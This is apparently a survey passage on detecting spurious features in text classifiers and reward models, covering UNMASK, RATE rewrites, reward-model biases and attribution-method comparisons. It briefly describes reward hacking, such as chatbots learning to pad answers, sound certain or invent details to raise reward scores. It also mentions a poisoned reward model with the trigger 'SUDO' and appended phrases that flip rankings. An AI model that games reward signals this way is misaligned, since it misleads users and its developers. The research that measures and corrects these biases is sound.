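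The ranking reversed under a different repair, called product of experts. A small model is given only which rules are true of each comment, and training multiplies its probabilities by the main model's. Learning what the rules already predict then does little to lower the main model's training loss. UNMASK's rules gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.96%, while the unfiltered PMI words gave 69.34%. Compared with the average of the three simpler sources, UNMASK's version was up to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments and up to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic ones, and both differences held for all eight identities. Accuracy averaged over the sixteen groups was nearly the same for every source, so the choice depends on whether false alarms or missed abuse matter more.

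On MNLI, product of experts was the better repair and raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. Retraining the last layer reduced BERT's measured reliance on the verified features by 62%, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%, so reducing reliance on a list of features does not guarantee a better classifier.

Other repairs avoid naming groups. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2025) select features by counterfactual reasoning and reweight the training examples. They report results that are sometimes competitive with those of methods that use group labels.

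### Preference data

The first three stages of UNMASK need no classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava ran them on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Each item pairs a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the rules predict which answer was chosen.

| Part of the benchmark | Feature of the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
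| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Refusal of a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

In the sixth part, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates was significant.

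Many of these features are structural, and a count of single words would have missed them. However, they are correlations in a benchmark, and the test did not use a reward model. Some are probably not spurious. For example, refusing to give out personal information is presumably the right answer to many of the safety prompts. In Ties, the names of the Harry Potter houses are associated with chosen answers at an odds ratio of 3.60, perhaps because one of the questions was about them. The phrase in Math and the headers in Factuality are more likely to be artefacts, because neither makes an answer more correct.

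### Does BERT ignore sentiment words?

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to film reviews, where its rules were lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent". They had enough examples to test five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT relied on none of them. The average change was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. They had expected this, because sentiment words express what the task measures, and they present it as a sign that the test works. In places they make the stronger claim that models have learned to ignore these words.

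That stronger claim doesn't follow. An edit has to remove "terrible" but keep the review negative, and GPT-4o can do this by replacing the word with a synonym such as "dreadful" or by deleting one of several complaints. A classifier that depended entirely on sentiment words would still give the same answer, because the edited review would still contain some. The prompt forbids synonyms, but the automatic checks cover only the rule and the label, and the human reviewer looked at no sentiment edits.

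Other experiments suggest that BERT relies heavily on such words. Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers edit negative reviews to make them positive. The workers most often deleted words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste", and added words such as "great", "best" and "amazing". BERT, trained on 19,000 unedited reviews, classified 88.3% of the revised reviews correctly, so its predictions usually changed with the edits. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on a smaller set of reviews without the passages that workers had edited, it did no better than guessing.

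Ravuru and Srivastava's own data also suggest that BERT uses the words listed in the eight IMDB rules. Erasing the directions for these rules from BERT's activations lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure probably removes more than the listed words, so the drop overstates their importance, but it would be surprising if BERT had been ignoring them.

The edits therefore show only that BERT can make the same prediction without these particular words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion. They don't test whether BERT gives the words too much weight, for example by labelling "I expected a terrible film and loved every minute" negative. Testing that requires keeping the word and editing the rest of the review so that its correct label changes. As Joshi and colleagues point out, altering a feature tests only whether it is necessary for the prediction, not whether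 it is sufficient.

UNMASK's screening stage is closer to a test of sufficiency, because it uses texts whose label contradicts the rule. All eight IMDB rules passed it, which means BERT was unusually likely to call a positive review negative if it contained words like "terrible". Such reviews may just be mixed and hard to classify, but the result is weak evidence of a real shortcut, which the editing stage then discarded.

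MNLI suffers less from this problem, because an edit can remove the negation entirely and still leave a contradiction.

### Editing style without changing anything else

A line of Python can count words or measure length, but it can't detect formality or sarcasm. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK therefore misses biases of style and topic. Its lists of identity words only partly cover concept bias.

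A developer can tell a language model to make a text more formal and change nothing else, but the model usually changes other things too. For example, Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

Unintended edits can distort the estimated effect of a feature. In one experiment, researchers planted typos in IMDB reviews that begin with a vowel. A reward model gave one such review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of", a score of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

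RATE has the language model rewrite the rewrite, so that the text begins with a vowel again but no longer has typos. This version also scored −5.6, and the difference between the two rewrites is zero, as it should be. For a text $x$ that has the feature, the estimate is

$$\delta=f\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x,0),1)\big)-f\big(\mathrm{Re}(x,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(x,0)$ is the text rewritten without the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts it back. Rewriting 25,000 IMDB reviews twice cost about $60.

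The correction works if the side effects are equally likely in both directions and simply add to the score. Style edits could easily break the first condition, because a language model might correct typos when it makes a text formal and introduce some when it makes the text casual. The effect of the typos would then count as an effect of formality. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) addresses this problem statistically. It models the rest of the text alongside the feature and estimates how wrong the result could be if that model leaves something out.

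### Combining the reasons from many comparisons

Before anyone can test a style by rewriting, someone has to suspect it. The simplest way to get suggestions is to show a language model the whole dataset and ask what distinguishes the texts. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, propose many small comparisons instead:

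1. A language model reads two texts, describes how they differ and names the one that has more of each property.
2. A second call groups descriptions that mean the same thing into shared features.
3. A statistical model uses all the comparisons to estimate a score for every text on every feature.
4. A filter removes features whose scores are too uncertain.

The third stage is a choice model, a type of model that infers hidden quantities from repeated choices. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two texts' true scores on feature $k$, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Then

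$$P(\text{feature } k \text{ mentioned})=\sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta)+\gamma_k\big)$$

$$P(\text{first text named}\mid \text{mentioned})=\sigma(\Delta+\beta)$$

The constant $\gamma_k$ reflects how readily the language model mentions the feature, and $\beta$ reflects its bias toward the text that comes first. If $\gamma_k=-2$, the chance of a mention is 21% when the two texts have equal scores and 50% when their scores differ by 2. The lack of a mention therefore suggests that the two texts are similar on that feature.

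Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters for a software job, in which they had planted 16 properties for it to recover.

| Method | Planted properties found | Reported features that match exactly one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and choice model | 16 of 16 | 16 of 21 | $3.45 |
| GPT-5.4 reads all the letters | 13 of 16 | 13 of 21 | $0.26 |
| Several agents each read a sample | 12 of 16 | 11 of 23 | $2.35 |

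Scoring each letter several times raised the cost of the direct approach to $3.42, but it still found only 13 of the properties. Most of the gain in recovery seems to come from the comparisons. When a language model scored the features produced by the comparisons, without the choice model, it found 15 or 16 of the properties, but fewer of the features it reported matched exactly one property.

This is a fairer test than rediscovering MNLI's well-known artefacts, but the planted properties were mostly facts that matter to an employer, such as years of experience and level of education. The letters also varied in fluency, the one clearly stylistic property, which Arnaudo and colleagues treated as irrelevant to the job and left out of the 16. Someone looking for spurious features would want to know whether the method found it. The properties were also nearly uncorrelated by design, whereas a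 spurious feature often occurs together with relevant ones.

A second experiment did produce features of style, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The method derived 29 features from 300 exchanges. These included confrontational tone, concrete illustrations and structured rebuttals. Together, the 29 features identified the more persuasive of two replies 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for 3,205 hand-made features and 59.3% for reply length alone.

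Like word counts, these scores describe the data, and neither experiment checked what a trained classifier relies on. If a classifier of persuasive replies seemed to penalise a confrontational tone, a developer would still have to test this by rewriting some replies to be calmer, rewriting those to be confrontational again, and comparing the classifier's scores for the two versions.

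## Biases found in reward models and other classifiers in use

A *reward model* is a text classifier that developers use to train chatbots. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first response:

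$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2.5 points to 92%.

Developers train language models to write responses that a reward model scores highly, so a spurious feature can do more damage in a reward model than in a spam filter. A spam filter misjudges messages that happen to contain the feature, whereas a language model learns to put the feature into its own responses, for example by padding them if padding raises the score. Researchers call this reward hacking.

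UNMASK's RewardBench2 correlations describe only a benchmark. The studies below tested reward models themselves.

### Five suspected biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features common in chatbots' writing: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to make a pair of responses to each, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair.

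Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on preference data from the AI company Skywork. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of this probably reflects ordinary differences in taste, and the researchers acknowledge that their human judgements may be noisy.

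List formatting had one of the strongest effects on the models, which preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. But people preferred it about as often, and the disagreement was only 12.6%. List formatting is a relevant feature if a reward model is meant to predict what people choose, but if it is meant to recognise the better answer, people may have the same bias as the model.

Three chatbots used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

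To find where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of two responses contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that training amplified small imbalances in the data.

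That is plausible, but an imbalance of 54.4% is slight, and they did not train a model on data without it to see whether the bias disappeared. The rewritten responses may also contain far more jargon than the training data. One says that exercise promotes "adipocyte lipolysis". People may like a little technical language and dislike a lot, while the model learned only to reward jargon. The bias could also come from the underlying language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models and found that they inherit some of their values from the language models they are built on.

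To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further with added examples in which the rejected response had been rewritten to contain a bias. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly because it fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did and now favoured them too little. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting one bias can redirect a language model's training towards another bias correlated with it.

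### Old biases in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. It measured length bias on school maths problems, where a solution can become longer without becoming more correct. Each model had to choose between a correct solution and an incorrect one of about 184 words. The correct solution averaged 171 words in its short version and 477 in its padded version. The last column shows the result after a correction described below.

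| Reward model | Short solution | Padded solution | Padded, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but its preference for padding raised its accuracy to 84% when the correct solutions were padded. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and their accuracy fell. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Part of the drop may instead come from mistakes that the language model introduced when it padded the solutions. On RewardBench2, the newer models' scores still correlate positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47, perhaps because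 the longer answers there are often better. Judged by that correlation alone, these models would appear to favour long answers.

Overconfidence and sycophancy also persist. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. When two wrong answers differed only in the hedge, the models usually preferred the one without it. On maths questions, Skywork's Llama model chose the hedged version only 0.7% of the time. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain when it is wrong.

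In a test for sycophancy, a wrong suggestion from the user was added to questions that each reward model had previously judged correctly. The models then preferred the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Biases can also differ between models. A comparison using *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found that a Skywork model penalised confident wording and formatting, while another model, ArmoRM, rewarded both. A model could penalise both "I'm not entirely sure" and exaggerated certainty, so the apparent conflict between the results for confidence and hedging may not be real.

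Fein and colleagues report two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. In one, accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the position of the correct option. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option and the others favoured the first. For Skywork's Llama model, accuracy differed between first and last position by 24.3 points on maths questions but by at most 3.1 on three other datasets, so a test on only those three would have missed the bias.

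The other bias is towards the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the rest, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. They take this as evidence that rewards depend on familiar styles. But they did not rewrite any responses in another style, so the correlations may instead arise because good responses are more probable under that model.

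### Which biases a linear correction removes

The correction in the table removes one direction from the reward model's activations. Fein and colleagues average the last-layer activations for texts with a feature, subtract the average for texts without it, and scale the difference to length 1. Calling this direction $p$, they replace each activation vector $h$ with

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

so the final score can no longer depend on how far $h$ points along $p$.

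The correction worked well for hedging. The average loss of accuracy had ranged from 9 to 31 points across the models, and it fell to less than 2 points in every one. The correction also reduced length bias in all five models, though only slightly in Skywork's Llama model. For answer order in multiple-choice questions, it greatly reduced the DeBERTa model's bias but did not change the bias of Skywork's Llama model. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

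The correction for sycophancy also removed useful behaviour. After the correction to the AllenAI model, the rate at which a user's correct suggestion helped it get a maths question right fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

To see how the models encode each feature, Fein and colleagues trained a linear probe, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The table gives the range of AUC across the five reward models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

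| Bias | AUC of the first probe | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer order | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Length, hedging and answer order therefore each seem to be encoded mostly along one direction, except that the smallest Skywork model still encoded length after that direction was removed. Fein and colleagues consider sycophancy and style more complex and entangled with the quality of the response.

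The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. Removing one direction left about as little of the bias for style as it did for length. For sycophancy, the probe had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, which requires knowing the answer. Agreement itself may well have a simple direction. The difficulty would then be that a model needs to recognise agreement but gives it too much weight, as a classifier for natural language inference does with negation. This would fit the August 2026 experiment on feature strength, in which going along with a false claim was one of the hardest features for a classifier to learn.

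### Searching without a list of suspects

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose biases, whereas Bharadwaj and Fein began with ones they already suspected. One language model looks at several responses with their scores and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models edit responses to add or remove each feature, and a program measures the average change in reward. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges that it makes the response worse. A language model then writes variations of the most promising features for another round.

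A search of Skywork's Llama model, the top model on RewardBench2 at the time, used prompts on 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases. Ten passed a final test on new prompts with rewrites by three language models.

The strangest bias was the reward model's preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search began with spelling mistakes, which the reward model disliked, only because one sampled response happened to contain a typo. It then moved to repeated words and then to extra spacing.

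Another bias favoured unsourced quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then had the rewriters add plausible false details about such events. This raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the altered version only 16% of the time. Training a language model on these scores would strongly reinforce inventing details.

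The search also showed that a bias can depend heavily on the topic. Adding a list changed the reward by 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts and by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

Some of the confirmed biases are debatable. One was suggesting a mental health professional to distressed users who wanted support for a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. Wang and colleagues checked the candidates by hand, but whether a feature is undesirable still depends heavily on the judge.

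*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to explain individual reward scores. Given a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, the explainer names behaviours that might account for the difference. Another model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. To train the explainer further, the paper used the explanations that passed, along with others that failed.

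On new pairs, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both edits, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small, so some explanations probably passed by luck.

To find biases, they kept only explanations that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. From 50 pairs scored by a model called RM-Mistral-7B, they obtained six:

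- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- assertive wording
- repeating details from the user's prompt
- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
- adding numerical estimates of uncertainty

The first three biases were not really discoveries, because GPT-4o wrote the explainer's first training examples from instructions that listed length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts. The training data also included pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues. The last three biases are better evidence that the method can find something new.

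He and colleagues then retrained RM-Mistral-7B on examples in which only the rejected response had one of the biases. Accuracy on a benchmark for reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect responses that have misled a reward model, without naming a bias. The researchers altered correctly ranked pairs of responses until the model's ranking reversed. They either had GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most affected the score or appended phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe". For a deliberately poisoned model, they also used the trigger word "SUDO".

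A small classifier was then trained to tell altered pairs from original ones. For Skywork's Llama model and paraphrases of Anthropic's harmlessness data, it was right 94.6% of the time using SAE latents and 50.9% using the original activations. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases but not the original texts, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording.

An adjustment learned from the latents restored the correct ranking for 81.3% of the pairs with appended phrases, but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. The latents highlighted the appended phrases in the first case and words throughout the text in the second. As with the word attributions described earlier, this evidence is easiest to interpret when the bias involves a particular phrase.

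### Uneven errors in other classifiers

A *subgroup audit* can be more useful than a search for spurious features when a classifier affects people directly. The auditor divides the test texts by who wrote them or whom they mention, and compares the groups' error rates.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) audited four detectors of AI-written text on 208,166 pairs of human and AI documents covering 41 subgroups. It scored the detectors only on the human-written texts, because an AI text that imitates a group's writing does not come from a member of that group. The table shows the share of these texts that each detector correctly labelled as human.

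| Human-written texts | Desklib | E5-small | Radar | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 77% | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Essays by other students | 85% | 24% | 65% | 23% |
| African American Vernacular English | 20% | 71% | 52% | 98% |
| Standard American English | 35% | 97% | 72% | 99% |
| Gen Z slang | 12% | 4% | 4% | 99% |
| The same sentences in standard English | 41% | 55% | 30% | 97% |

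The last two rows are the clearest evidence of a style bias, because their sentences have the same content. Three of the four detectors did much worse on the slang. The two dialects come from different collections, so the gap in results between them may also reflect topic or length. ZipPy, which measures how well a text compresses, recognised nearly all the dialect texts but only 13% to 26% of the essays in the demographic comparisons, so its results depended far more on the type of text than on the writer's background.

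These figures may be unreliable, because Basu and colleagues also report precision well below 100%, which is impossible if every text in the test is human-written and "human" is the correct answer.

Wessel and Horych (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, audited a RoBERTa classifier that detects biased wording in news sentences. They inserted the names of different groups into template sentences whose correct label should not depend on the group. The F1 score was 0.91 for left-wing groups and 0.80 for right-wing groups. Each category had only two biased and two unbiased templates, so the difference might not hold for other sentences.

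In another of their tests, which points more directly to a cause, the classifier recognised 92% of unbiased sentences, but only 48% of those that quoted somebody else's biased statement. It apparently reacts to loaded words regardless of who is speaking, which the gap between political groups alone would not have revealed. LIME had suggested the same, since it gave the highest attributions to rare, emotional words such as "heartlessness".

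### Why nobody can count the misses

Researchers who plant a shortcut choose its form, strength and direction in advance. They would be unlikely to plant a bias toward triple spaces, or a bias toward lists that affects only how-to guides. The length penalty in newer reward models came from an attempt to remove a bias toward longer responses, and the values that Christian and colleagues studied came from an earlier stage of training. Only tests of real models can show that such biases occur and how large they are.

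Of the 17 candidate biases Wang and colleagues found, 10 passed the final test, which shows how often the search raised a false alarm. It doesn't show how many biases the search missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's biases. To estimate the misses, they had to go back to planting biases artificially.

Wang and Fein each tested the same Skywork model but found mostly different biases. Fein did not look for extra spaces or invented quotations, and Wang did not report answer-order bias. Because the two studies used different prompts and looked for different kinds of feature, the small overlap can't be used to estimate the total number of biases, but it does suggest that a further search would find more.

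## Which detectors find which types of bias

The fairest way to rank detectors would be to run them all on one classifier with known shortcuts. Researchers have seldom done this, and the broadest comparisons use images. For text, researchers have published a few narrower comparisons and many studies of a single kind of detector, each on its own data.

### Suspected and unknown shortcuts in images

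Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers applied 15 attribution methods and compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on a similarity scale where two random images score almost 0 and identical images score 1. The other two scored below 0.08.

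In a separate test, 54 people looked at heat maps for a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one with a background shortcut. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heat maps marked the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. People can't detect a shortcut this way when it happens to give the right answer.

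In the bird and dog pictures, the shortcut was always in view. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the developer doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. If $x'$ is the image $x$ with the signal added and $j$ is the class that goes with the signal, the reliance score is

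$$P\big(f(x')=j \mid f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Models above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and models below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as clean.

The experiment compared three families of detector: influence functions, the image versions of word-highlight methods, and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV computes the share of a class's images for which a small step along a concept vector raises the class's score.

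When the researchers knew the signal, attributions and TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but were poor at detecting the blur. Influence functions ranked more of the contaminated training images near the top for all three signals. But attributions and influence functions needed an image that contained the signal, and TCAV needed someone to name the signal as a concept. Without that image or concept, none of the three methods reliably revealed the problem.

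The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model, and warned half of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
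| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, the heat maps and TCAV scores still had some effect, since the median rating was one point lower for the shortcut model than for the clean one. But a rating of 3 would stop few people from using the model.

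### False alarms on clean models

A detector should also report nothing when a model doesn't have the shortcut. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to clean models. The table gives the similarity between each heat map and an ideal one that marks only the tag, first for a model that relied on the tag and then for a clean model.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
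|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the heat maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly in the clean model as in the biased one, and plain gradients highlighted it more strongly in the clean model. A developer who added a tag to test whether the clean model relied on it would therefore have wrongly concluded that it did. One possible reason is that a tag has sharp edges, which these methods may pick up whether or not the prediction depends on them.

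TCAV raised fewer false alarms in this experiment, but its concept vectors can capture the wrong feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that the linear probes used to create such vectors often reach high accuracy by using features that merely correlate with the concept. For example, a probe for formal writing might measure length instead. The ICON experiments on skin photographs produced the same kind of error.

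Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations are useless for unknown shortcuts. They argue that the earlier evaluation has serious weaknesses and that some explanations contain relevant information that new techniques could use. Adebayo and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. On images without a tag, gradient heat maps from the clean and shortcut models differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But heat maps from two clean models might also differ, and a developer with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

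### How far the image results carry over

Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say that their findings may not generalise to other kinds of data. The result about unknown shortcuts probably carries over to text, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to images. A highlight can only mark something in the text shown, so a reader who never sees a review with a rating can't learn from highlights that ratings matter.

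Shortcuts may be even harder for people to find in text than in images, because people can take in a page of X-rays at a glance but have to read reviews one by one. In the user study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, nine graduate students using the best method found fewer than half of the planted shortcuts, even though they already knew that the shortcuts were specific words.

The false-alarm rates are less likely to carry over to text. Text has no visual edges, and a shared word such as "the" may attract attribution for different reasons. Bastings and colleagues checked the accuracy of clean text classifiers but scored the highlights only on models that had learned the shortcut. Their test therefore can't show how often highlights would mark "zeroa" in a model that ignores it.

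The ranking of methods also differs between image and text studies. In the image study, only TCAV led people to reject a shortcut model, but it was the least useful method in the text comparison described below.

### Comparisons on text

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' 2021 comparison is still the broadest for text. They looked for known and unknown artefacts in several datasets using word counts, word highlights, influential examples and their combined method. On IMDB, they first confirmed that BERT used the ratings that appear in reviews. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of predictions, and replacing it with the most extreme rating for the opposite label flipped 38%.

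Highlights then revealed the rating in most reviews, while influential examples alone never did. One of the five words with the highest PMI was a number, while numbers reached only the top ten by z-statistic. Finding the rating was harder with these two statistics, though, because they were computed over the whole training set, whereas every test review contained a rating.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues summarise their results as follows:

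| Artefact | Highlights | Influential examples | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in film reviews | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word overlap in HANS | No | Yes | Yes |
| Punctuation in tweets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Question template in BoolQ | No | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for highlights and word overlap rests on an argument, since they didn't run highlights alone on HANS.

The few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 that cover text are narrow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with logistic regression, Jiang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a language model that reads the texts, and Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with single-word statistics. None of these studies tested influential training examples as a detector.

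*Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, covers more families of methods, applying LIME, SHAP, TCAV and SAEs to two classifiers based on RoBERTa. SHAP resembles LIME but divides the prediction among the words by averaging each word's contribution over many combinations of the others. One classifier identifies which of six programming languages a piece of code is written in, with over 99.9% accuracy. The other sorts web requests by type of attack and does poorly on new data.

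LIME and SHAP worked well on individual texts. In one web request, LIME gave the word "filename" a high score for the wrong type of attack, and deleting the word changed the prediction. When Marmello wrote a Python function with a variable called "end", which is a keyword in Ruby, LIME attributed the model's score for Ruby entirely to that word.

Averaging the scores over 360 code samples was much less useful. The top word for Go was "MockTracer", an identifier from one program. A word that occurs only once keeps its full score in such an average. PMI similarly gives very high scores to words that occur once.

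TCAV failed, as most concept vectors did not differ significantly from random ones and the rest pointed to the wrong tokens. For the "comment" concept, none of the five highest-scoring tokens came from a comment in the code. The adaptation to text may partly explain the failure, because TCAV needs inputs of equal length and Marmello had to truncate, pad or average the texts. Some concepts also had only about 50 examples.

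The thesis rates SAEs as the most useful of the four. Some latents grouped related tokens, such as "public", "private" and "protected". Deleting a latent's top tokens changed more predictions than deleting random ones. One latent that seemed to represent "throw" and "raise" also included "end" and "def", so its apparent meaning was misleading. Part of the effect may come from frequency, since "end" and "def" occur in many programs.

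This is weak evidence for a ranking. Neither classifier had a planted shortcut, so Marmello could not count what each method missed. Many of the tokens found are also relevant, such as "def", which is good evidence that code is in Python or Ruby. Marmello noticed a structural bias by editing inputs during testing. Replacing tabs with four spaces sometimes changed the predicted language considerably.

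### The evidence by bias type

The next two tables combine these comparisons with the separate studies of text. "Works" means the detector revealed a bias of that type, and "if suspected" means someone had named the bias first. "Fails" means the detector missed the bias or couldn't tell whether the classifier relied on the feature or only encoded it. The tables omit partial-input tests because those tests don't identify a feature.

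| Detector | Word bias | Pattern bias | Structural bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in the data | Works: Gururangan and colleagues | Works with a grammar: Friedman and colleagues | Works if suspected: Gururangan and colleagues |
| Errors and weak models | Works if suspected: Sanh and colleagues | Untested | Fails: Singh |
| Word highlights | Works: Bastings and colleagues | Works with the right settings: Bastings and colleagues | Untested |
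| Influential examples | Fails without highlights: Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Works for a question template: Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Untested |
| Probes and concept vectors | Untested | Untested | Works for a final full stop: Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoders | Works: Marks and colleagues | Untested | Works for a final full stop: Kantamneni and colleagues |
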